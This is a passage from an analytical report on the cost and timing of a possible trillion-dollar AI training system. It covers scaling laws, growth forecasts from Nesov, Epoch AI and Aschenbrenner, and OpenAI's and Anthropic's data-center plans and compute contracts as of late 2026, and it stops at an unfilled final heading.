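# Whether a trillion-dollar AI training system will be built, and what would happen to scaling if it is not

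## What is a trillion-dollar training system?

A training system is the set of chips, network equipment, buildings and power supply that can work together to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest systems of 2026 cost tens of billions of dollars. If spending keeps growing as it did in the mid-2020s, a single system will cost about a trillion dollars around 2030. Whether anyone builds one depends on who can pay for it, how fast manufacturers and utilities can supply chips and electricity, and whether governments and local residents allow the construction. If nobody does, AI's growth will have to come from cheaper computing and better methods.

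### Training and compute

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, with rules for combining them. Training sets those numbers. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later stages refine the model, such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the procedure reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Pretraining alone takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by about a hundred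 experts.

Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, and "compute" means both the capacity to do that arithmetic and the amount done. A FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text the model learns from. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion fragments, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100 chip sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or 100,000 of them on a fast network about a month. The H100 is the industry's standard for comparison, so analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up different machines.

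Developers keep buying compute because more of it has reliably made models better. Under a relationship called a scaling law, a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, roughly as error = A × C^(−α), where C is compute and A and α are constants estimated from experiments. If α is 0.05, close to what OpenAI researchers measured in 2020, ten times the compute cuts the error by only 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) reports a similar pattern in test scores, where steady gains in accuracy have required exponential growth in data, model size and training steps. Spending gets so large because a company that wants equal improvements must keep multiplying its compute.

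Scaling laws predict error, but useful abilities improve unevenly as error falls, and some arrive in jumps. Capability also depends on more than compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still beats it on a range of tests. This is an example of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, acknowledges that his proposals for regulating AI through its chips would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws failed or methods improved enough to make giant data centers unnecessary. Either development would also weaken the case for a trillion-dollar system.

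### Four sums that people confuse

The smallest figure people quote for the cost of AI is the cost of one training run. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put it at about $500 million in compute for the most advanced models, with $1–10 billion projected for the next generation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) projects $1–3 billion per model for late 2027. The cost has still risen steeply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives $4–5 million for GPT-3 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5, released less than five years later.

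A training run costs much less than the machine because it uses the chips for only a few months. The research group Epoch AI estimates from a cost model that a data center with one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff, maintenance, taxes and the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. A three-month run using the whole site would therefore cost about $2.1 billion. That is about a twentieth of the $44 billion that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates for building the site. At the same ratio, a three-month run on a trillion-dollar system would cost nearly $50 billion. This figure depends heavily on the useful life of the chips. The yearly cost per gigawatt is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

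The relevant sum in this report is the cost of the system. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?*, drawing on Epoch AI's tracker, lists costs of $12.9 billion for Colossus 1, a site that Elon Musk's company xAI recently built in Memphis, and $35.8 billion for its successor, Colossus 2.

A company's compute fleet, meaning all the compute it owns or rents, is bigger than any one system within it. The fleet trains new models, runs experiments and serves customers. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. The fleet also mixes chips of several ages in many places, and a company could not easily use all of them to train one model. The gap between fleet and system will probably widen. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that five hyperscalers (the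 largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) had capital expenditures of more than $400 billion in 2025 and were heading for more than $800 billion in 2026. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. At $160 billion a year, the average company in that group could buy a trillion dollars' worth of assets in a little over six years without ever building a trillion-dollar training system.

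Most of the startling numbers in the news are totals of multi-year contracts and plans, such as OpenAI's announced plan to spend $500 billion on data centers. These totals cover many sites. A rental contract also pays for electricity and the landlord's profit, and a customer may end up renting less than it announced. A company could sign a trillion dollars of such contracts while its largest single system was worth a tenth of that.

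### What a trillion dollars would buy

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that a representative training campus drawing 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. After cooling and electrical losses, about 167 megawatts remain for computing, enough for some 1,170 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each. The last column below scales his figures up to a trillion dollars.

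| | 200 MW campus | Share | Trillion-dollar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 68% | about $680 billion |
| Buildings, cooling, electrical fittings | $2.2 billion | 27% | about $270 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 5% | about $50 billion |
| Power drawn | 0.2 GW | | about 24 GW |

The result is the equivalent of 122 such campuses, with about 143,000 racks and ten million chips. Running around the clock, it would use as much electricity as 21 million average American households. The table's power cost is probably too low because it simply multiplies the cost for one campus. In an earlier draft, Van Nieuwerburgh describes that money as paying for substations, transmission upgrades and the connection to the grid. A 200-megawatt campus can often draw on existing power plants, but a 24-gigawatt system would need new ones, which somebody would have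 to pay for.

Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary by a factor of three. At the low end, Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports a Bloomberg calculation of about $30 billion for a site near Abilene, Texas. 許's *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！* reports an estimate of $47 billion from the broker Bernstein for a data center full of Vera Rubin racks, the Nvidia generation due for wide use in 2027. The racks account for $32 billion of this, and land, buildings and power for the other $15 billion. In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt cost $50–60 billion and would soon cost $80–100 billion, according to El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026). By October he was using a round $50 billion, which Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* describes as including land, power, buildings, computing equipment and cooling.

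The estimates differ partly in what they count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of power for the servers but nearer $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility's power, since cooling and losses use power without adding any computers. The chip generation also matters, because a newer rack does more calculations per watt and sells for more, so the price of a gigawatt can rise while the price of a calculation falls. A trillion dollars buys 20 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt and 24 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion. That range is a fair estimate of the system's size at 2026 prices, though Bloomberg's figure would give 33 GW and the top of Huang's forecast would give 10 GW.

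Compute is harder to estimate than power, but Microsoft's Fairwater data center gives a rough guide. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected it to cost more than $100 billion when complete and to hold the equivalent of 5 million H100s. At that rate, a trillion dollars would buy up to 50 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had delivered about 15 million worldwide by late 2025.

### Where the idea came from

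The phrase "trillion-dollar cluster" comes from "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", a chapter in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A cluster is a group of chips that work together. Aschenbrenner projected what the largest training cluster would look like if training compute kept growing at its recent rate of about tenfold every two years. All his figures are approximate.

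| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The row for 2026 has proved fairly accurate. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to be that year's most powerful data center, has a planned capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a power supply of about a gigawatt and an estimated cost within his range.

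Aschenbrenner's power figure for 2030, however, is 100 GW, four to five times the 20–24 GW that a trillion dollars buys at 2026 prices. The gap arises because power in his table rises tenfold with every tenfold rise in H100-equivalents, as if each future calculation would use as much electricity as it does on an H100. Cost rises more slowly, from $50,000 per H100-equivalent in 2022 to somewhat over $10,000 in 2030. Together, these figures imply that the price of a gigawatt of data center falls from $50 billion to little more than $10 billion, but no such fall has happened. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 100 GW would cost over $4 trillion. A trillion-dollar system would therefore strain the electricity supply much less than his table suggests. It would also contain fewer H100-equivalents than he projected, unless compute per dollar roughly doubles by 2030.

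A few months earlier, in February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted to raise $5–7 trillion. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would together use the money to build foundries, the factories that make chips. Fortune calculated that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023 and more than the US federal budget. The plan would have expanded the industry that supplies training systems, so it makes little sense to compare the sum with the price of one system.

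The blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, used the report to project future training costs. Each GPT model had cost 25 to 100 times as much to train as the one before. He took 30 times as typical and started from an "extremely unreliable" estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5, which gave $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. Those numbers now look too high, given that the leading runs of early 2026 cost about $500 million. His account of what drives the spending has held up better. He compared it to an epidemic, which grows when each case causes more than one new case and dies out when it causes fewer. If each generation of models attracts enough investment to pay for the next, or makes the next one cheap enough, spending keeps multiplying. Otherwise the boom fades, and bigger models come later, as chip factories and researchers slowly catch up.

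### Spending and price-performance

Alexander's slow path and his fast one differ in which of two quantities is growing. A system's compute, in FLOP/s, equals the money that goes into it multiplied by the FLOP/s that each dollar buys. The second quantity is price-performance, which analysts measure per dollar of equipment after adjusting for inflation. Growth rates therefore multiply:

growth in system compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

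Van Nieuwerburgh prices a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation at $4 million. 許 quotes Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack, which costs more partly because memory has become more expensive. Bernstein says the newer rack has 3.5 times the compute. It costs about 2.3 times as much, so each dollar buys roughly 1.5 times as much compute. A company that kept its spending constant between the two generations would get only that 1.5-fold increase, which is hardware-only growth, while one that doubled its spending would get about three times the compute.

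The identity is exact for equipment, and it holds for a whole system as long as buildings and power keep taking about a third of the money. It does not apply directly to the compute of a training run, because a developer can get more compute from the same system by running it longer or keeping more of its chips busy. The fivefold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues report for the largest models is growth in the compute of training runs, so it can exceed the growth of the systems they run on, but only as long as developers are willing to wait for the result.

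## When would the present trend reach a trillion dollars?

If the cost of the largest training systems keeps growing as it did from 2024 to 2026, one of them will cost a trillion dollars around the end of 2030. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, calculated this date in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), where he argued that the trend would probably not last that long. In one of his later projections, a trillion-dollar system is built two or three years later than this, and in another, none is built in the foreseeable future.

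### Nesov's calculation

Nesov compared three training systems built two years apart. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, used about 100,000 H100s, the next generation. For 2026 he used the site near Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe was building for OpenAI, with room for 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips.

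| Year | Chips | Peak FLOP/s | Cost | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given | built |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | built |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | under construction |
| 2028 | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | extrapolated |
| 2030 | | | $770 billion | extrapolated |

From 2022 to 2026, compute grows by a factor of about 160, or 3.55× a year. Nesov had costs for only the last two systems, from 2024 and 2026. The midpoints of those costs are $4.5 billion and $25 billion, so cost grows by a factor of 5.5 in two years, or 2.35× a year. He calculated price-performance by dividing cost by speed. The 2024 system cost about $45,000 for every 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The 2026 system costs about $55,000 per chip, but each chip does 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the same speed costs $22,000. Price-performance therefore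 doubles in two years, or about 1.4× a year, which matches the long-run trend that Epoch AI measured.

The rates for cost and price-performance multiply to 3.3 rather than 3.55 because they cover only 2024–2026. Compute grew 3.3× a year in that period, after growing 3.7× a year from 2022 to 2024. The growth rate for cost also depends on the period. If the rough figure of $500 million for a 2022 system in Aschenbrenner's table is right, cost grew 2.7× a year over the full four years.

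If costs keep growing 2.35× a year after 2026, a training system would go from $25 billion in 2026 to about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It would reach a trillion dollars four months later, in the spring of 2030 if the $25 billion system dates from the start of 2026. Nesov called the $140 billion system "still borderline plausible". He thought the $770 billion one would probably not be built unless AI had become far more capable by then, because nobody would otherwise have a reason to pay for it.

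One reply to his post estimates almost the same growth in compute from the supply side. In that estimate, chips improve 1.35× a year for a given area of silicon, production of AI chips grows 1.65× a year, and the share of those chips used in one training run grows 1.5× a year. Together these make 3.3× a year, though the share used in one run cannot grow forever.

### What the systems of 2026 cost

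The Abilene system was still a plan when Nesov used it, and it has since turned out much as he described. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), the last two of its eight buildings probably began operating around 1 November 2026. The site then held the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s, compared with the 1.1 million that Nesov's figures imply. Epoch AI estimates its cost at $31.2 billion, somewhat above his range. If the cost of the largest system grows 2.35× a year from that amount and date, it reaches a trillion dollars in late 2030.

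Both costs are estimates, not figures from a company's accounts. Nesov multiplied the number of racks by an all-in price of $4 million each. Epoch AI estimates a site's power, largely from permits and satellite images of its cooling equipment, and multiplies it by a fixed price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now sets that price at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, down from the $44 billion it used in 2025. A trillion dollars buys about 26 GW at this price.

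Epoch AI estimates costs at a fixed price per gigawatt, so its cost figures grow only as fast as power does. *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. That is very close to Nesov's 2.35× and draws on many more sites, but it supports his figure only if a gigawatt keeps costing the same. Epoch AI also finds that the record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, the same as Nesov's rate for 2024–2026. That estimate is based on only ten record-holding data points. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1×.

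The Colossus 2 site in Memphis is more expensive than Abilene. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site's cost rose from $9.1 billion in October 2025 to $35.8 billion in June 2026, and projects $58 billion for early 2027. Epoch AI puts the site's power draw in late November 2026 at 1,246 megawatts, or about $47 billion at the standard price. Growth to that figure from the $4.5 billion systems of September 2024 is 2.9× a year. But a site's cost is an upper limit on the cost of a training system within it. Colossus 2 serves three companies, SpaceXAI (the former xAI), Anthropic and the coding-software firm Cursor, and they may never use all of it to train one model.

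### A trillion-dollar fleet

Epoch AI has also extrapolated to a trillion dollars, but for a company's compute fleet. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year, and concluded that the trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. It based the growth rate on OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later.

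Epoch AI expected the trend to slow because larger projects need new data centers, power plants and eventually chip factories. It estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between deciding to build a system and being able to use it. This moves the date from around 2030 to around 2035.

The five-year delay depends on how investors behave. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion is a 67-fold increase, so if each factor of ten adds a year to the lead time, the trillion-dollar system would take less than two years longer to build than the $15 billion one. Epoch AI gets a longer delay because it assumes that investors wait to see what each system earns before committing to the next, so the extra lead time accumulates at every step. Companies that order the next system before the last one is running would be delayed much less. Epoch AI also allows that a tenfold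 increase might add only four months.

Nesov's 2030 date is for a single system and Epoch AI's is for a fleet, so the matching dates don't confirm each other. If the largest system makes up a third of the fleet and both grow 2.35× a year, the fleet reaches a trillion dollars about 15 months before the system does. A trillion-dollar fleet in 2030 would then mean a trillion-dollar system in 2031 or later. The lead-time argument also applies less directly to single systems, because developers can give training a larger share of the fleet. Epoch AI expected them to keep increasing the compute of training runs fivefold a year for another year or two this way.

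The $15 billion starting point now looks low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, the 2025 fleet would have cost about $57 billion to build, although OpenAI rents most of it. OpenAI's capacity has tripled each year, faster than the 2.2× that Epoch AI assumed. If it kept tripling, OpenAI would be using a trillion dollars' worth of equipment by the middle of 2028. At 2.2× a year, it would do so in 2029.

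Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last more than a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, and once they use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as the total supply does. Sustaining fourfold growth after that would require worldwide AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

### Nesov's revisions

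In October 2025, after OpenAI had announced contracts for about 7 GW spread over several sites, Nesov lowered his forecast for the largest training systems of 2027–2028 from 5 GW to 2 GW. He reasoned that a company planning much larger training runs would concentrate its construction at one big site so that it could use training methods that need fast connections between all the chips. OpenAI was not building this way. At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, a 2 GW system costs $60–100 billion, compared with $140 billion in his original series. Under the new forecast, the cost of the largest system grows only 1.5–2× a year from 2026 to 2028.

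Construction sites in late 2026 fit the lower figure. The largest planned data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of computing equipment due in the second quarter of 2028. It would cost about $86 billion at Epoch AI's standard price.

In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov expects 5 GW systems to train the models of 2029–2031. He estimates that training compute on that scale will cost each company $50 billion or more a year, and that serving customers will cost as much again. After that, he expects pretraining compute to grow little faster than price-performance, so spending on each new system would roughly level off. A 5 GW system costs $150–250 billion at the prices above, so on this projection growth would stop well short of a trillion dollars.

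A more detailed projection that Nesov made in 2026 is less pessimistic. It gives the size of the largest pretraining run for each year's models:

| Models of | Pretraining compute | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.9× a year |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.2× a year |

Nesov assumes that every training run lasts three months and uses 40% of the chips' capacity, so the systems' computing power grows at the same rates as the compute used in the runs. Dividing those rates by 1.4, the yearly growth factor for price-performance, gives cost growth of 2.8× a year until 2028 and 1.6× a year afterwards. He assumes 300 megawatts of equipment for the 2026 models, which would cost about $11 billion at Epoch AI's price. At these growth rates, the system would cost about $90 billion for the 2028 models and $360 billion for the 2031 models.

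If cost kept growing 1.6× a year after 2031, where Nesov's projection ends, a trillion-dollar system would train the models of 2033, so it would have to be ready in 2032 or very early in 2033. Nesov's power figures lead to the same date. He assigns 3 GW to pretraining the models of 2028 and 11 GW to those of 2031, and at 1.5× a year power reaches 26 GW two years later. In his earlier series, the trillion-dollar system was ready in 2030, two to three years sooner.

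This version is also looser about what counts as a system, because it doesn't require the equipment to be on one site. Nesov starts from all the compute a leading company would have, about 40 GW at the end of 2030, and assigns roughly a quarter to a third of it to pretraining in the later years. A trillion dollars of equipment in several states, joined by fast fiber for three months, would satisfy his projection even if no single site cost close to that much.

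### Other forecasts for 2030

Projections that start from earlier data also give later dates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9× a year, their power 2.0× and their compute 2.5×. It projected from these trends that the leading system of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. At 1.9× a year, the cost would reach a trillion dollars at the end of 2032. This covers only hardware, and including buildings and power supply would bring the date forward to about the middle of 2032.

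Their rate is lower than Nesov's largely because half of the period it covers came before ChatGPT, when companies had much less reason to spend. It therefore understates how fast cost grew in 2024–2026. It may better predict growth after the boom, since it averages over periods of high and low enthusiasm.

Forecasts based on electricity also fall short of a trillion dollars in 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI, a power-industry research institute, forecast in a white paper that the largest training runs that year would draw 4–16 GW. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the equipment and buildings for such a run would cost $150–610 billion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise projects investments of "hundreds of billions of dollars" for the largest models.

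### How far the date moves

The date depends on two numbers, the cost of the largest system today and the yearly growth in that cost. If C is today's cost in billions of dollars and g is the growth factor, the number of years left is

ln(1000 / C) / ln(g)

The table applies this to Abilene and to Colossus 2.

| Yearly growth in cost | Basis for the rate | From Abilene ($31 billion) | From Colossus 2 ($47 billion) |
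|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | slightly above the rise to Colossus 2 since 2024 | end of 2029 | autumn 2029 |
| 2.35× | Nesov's rate for 2024–2026 | late 2030 | mid-2030 |
| 1.8× | growth in line with world chip sales | autumn 2032 | early 2032 |
| 1.6× | Nesov's 2026 projection after 2028 | early 2034 | spring 2033 |

If the cost of the largest system grows 3× a year, the date moves forward by less than a year, while growth of 1.8× delays it by almost two years. The 1.8× case deserves the most attention. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The computing power of the largest site has grown 3.3× a year, so that site has been taking a rising share of new chips. If its share stops rising, its computing power will grow 2.5× a year, and with price-performance improving 1.4× a year, its cost will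 grow 1.8×.

The starting cost matters less than the growth rate. At 2.35× a year, cost doubles in under ten months, so a twofold error in the estimate for today's system would shift the date by less than ten months. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, and a cost error of that size would shift the date by about five months.

A change in equipment prices would move the date even if companies built at the same pace. If a gigawatt comes to cost $80 billion, the low end of Jensen Huang's June 2026 forecast, a trillion dollars buys only 12.5 GW. A site that grew from Colossus 2's present size at the recent 2.3× a year would reach that power in the autumn of 2029, almost a year before it reached 26 GW. Prices could also fall: a reply to Nesov's 2025 post predicts that most of Nvidia's profit margin will disappear by 2030, which would make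 data centers with its chips 30–60% cheaper. With the same growth in compute, the cost would then reach a trillion dollars between five months and a year later.

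## How large are the systems being built and ordered now?

As of early December 2026, no company is building a trillion-dollar training system. The largest project any lab has signed up for is a campus in Ohio for OpenAI, which would cost about half a trillion dollars by 2032 and still lacks a final agreement with the county. Anthropic's compute contracts add up to roughly a trillion dollars, but they cover many sites and four families of chips, and the payments run until 2045.

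### What each lab has

OpenAI is unusual in disclosing its total capacity, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. For the other labs, Epoch AI relies on reported cloud bills, chip purchases and known sites, so the figures below the table's first row are rougher.

| Lab | End of 2025 | Expected later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 5–6 GW at the end of 2026, "low double-digit" GW in 2027 |
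| Anthropic | 1.4 GW, or 1 million or more | 5–6 GW at the end of 2026 |
| Google | about 5 million owned, probably less than half for Google DeepMind | 2 million at its Goodnight site in October 2027 |
| Meta | 2.3 million owned, perhaps half for its frontier lab | 3.7 million at its Hyperion site at the start of 2028 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 1.5 GW at Colossus 2 in 2027 |

The forecasts for the end of 2026 come from outside analysts. The 2027 figure comes from OpenAI's internal plans, and the 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic comes from a memo by its rival OpenAI. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, a fleet of 5–6 GW costs $150–180 billion to build. If "low double-digit" means 12 GW at the end of 2027, OpenAI would be using about $360 billion worth of data centers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute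 in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Google and Meta own more chips than OpenAI rents, but their AI labs get only part of them. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs recommendation systems. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which content and ads people see on Instagram. SpaceXAI has the largest single site and rents much of its capacity to a competitor, Anthropic, which has taken all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

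A large fleet can also consist of fairly small sites. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed 17 Google sites and projected that they would together hold about 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. The largest, in New Albany, Ohio, would have 330,000, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now.

### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 GW of computing capacity for 20 years at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, would build and own the data center. OpenAI wants the capacity for both training and its products, and would start paying for each part only once SB Energy completes it.

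According to Nvidia (2026), the sole supplier of the site's AI chips, this campus will have 8 GW of computing equipment, supported by at least 10 GW of new generation. The 10 GW figure often used for the campus refers to the power plants. Nvidia has secured space for the first 4.25 GW of computing equipment and has an option on the other 3.75 GW. The first 800 MW are due in 2028 and can largely use the local utility's existing lines. Everything after that needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction would continue until 2032.

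Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land* gives the usual price of $500 billion. That is $62 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, well above Epoch AI's standard $38 billion, but the costs of the parts could add up to about $497 billion. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reports that chip purchases could reach $350 billion. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment would add about $110 billion at the $14 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimated in 2025. Tech Jack Solutions lists a reported $33 billion for gas-fired generation and $4.2 billion for the grid.

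Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, has said that the investment could eventually reach $1 trillion. That would be $125 billion per gigawatt for 8 GW, above the top of Jensen Huang's forecast. Son's figure is easier to explain as a total over the life of the campus. Huang expects OpenAI to upgrade the site repeatedly with new generations of chips, and a second full set at the same price would bring the total to about $850 billion. Spending a trillion dollars this way would not produce a trillion-dollar system, because each set of chips would replace the one before.

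The project is at an early stage. On 18 November the commissioners of Pike County approved a non-binding term sheet, an outline of the deal (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). Six days later the county's lawyer told a public meeting that "nothing has been decided" (Tackett, 2026, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*). The lawyer described a campus of up to 17 data centers and 25,000–30,000 construction workers.

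The power supply is no further along. O'Connell reports in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing* that Ohio's siting board will hold a public hearing on 10 December on a 1.77 GW gas plant for the campus. Developers have presented plans for a second plant of up to 5 GW at local information meetings. The utility AEP Ohio is studying a high-voltage line but has not chosen a route. Together, the two plants would supply less than 7 GW of the planned 10 GW.

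OpenAI has other large sites in development. It is contracting for 3.2 GW of electricity for a campus near Savannah, Georgia, to be delivered in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (2026). Three residents sued on 6 November over how officials had negotiated the project. The campus's $20 billion price is only about $6 billion per gigawatt, so it almost certainly excludes the chips. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to hold 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

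OpenAI's total commitments are harder to establish because its filing for a share sale is confidential. In November 2025, Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A few months later, the press reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending through 2030.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's commitments are better documented, because in late September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential version of the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). CNA carries the Reuters report, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over about ten years with six partners, and about 80% of this was payable whether or not it used the capacity. Its contracts with Broadcom ($161 billion), Google ($111 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31 billion) add up to about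 that share. The conditional remainder consisted of up to $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI's chips, which Anthropic could mostly cancel with 90 days' notice, and an agreement with the chipmaker AMD expected to exceed $20 billion.

The public version of 26 October listed more and larger contracts. The table follows the list in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. TPUs are AI chips designed by Google, and Trainium is Amazon's equivalent.

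| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPU | about $161 billion | five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | no |
| Google | TPU | at least $114.5 billion | to 2033 | no |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | to 2036 | no |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
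| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | to 2033 | no |
| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | only if Nscale delivers late or badly |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | partly, if Lambda fails to lease a building in time |
| AMD | AMD | over $20 billion expected | from 2027 | no, but no fixed sum |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPU | $125–150 billion estimated | delivery 2028–2031 | not stated |

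Anthropic can leave most of the contracts marked "no" if the supplier breaches them. Tom's Hardware adds the amounts up to $782–807 billion, but this total mixes minimums, maximums and estimates.

Anthropic left the total for its purchase commitments and leases blank in October and filled it in a week later. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports a total of $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November. By 10 November it was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150–175 billion in agreements without fixed dollar commitments, which brings the total to about $1.05–1.08 trillion.

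The rise from $518 billion to $900.9 billion in six weeks exaggerates how fast Anthropic was signing contracts. The first total covered six partners and about a decade, while the second includes every commitment and lease up to 2045. The contracts in the table with a stated amount, minimum or maximum come to $637 billion, so at least $264 billion of the new total must come from deals that Anthropic did not describe. Some of these may be long building leases, which would fit the late end date and Anthropic's stated move from rented cloud services toward dedicated data centers. But some of the growth was real, since the maximum for SpaceXAI rose by $36 billion between the two versions.

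Anthropic gives no capacity in gigawatts. InterCapital lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of TPUs from Google and Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. AMD has also agreed to supply up to 2 GW. These deals alone come to about 10 GW, seven times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, though the capacity will arrive over several years.

### From contracts to a system

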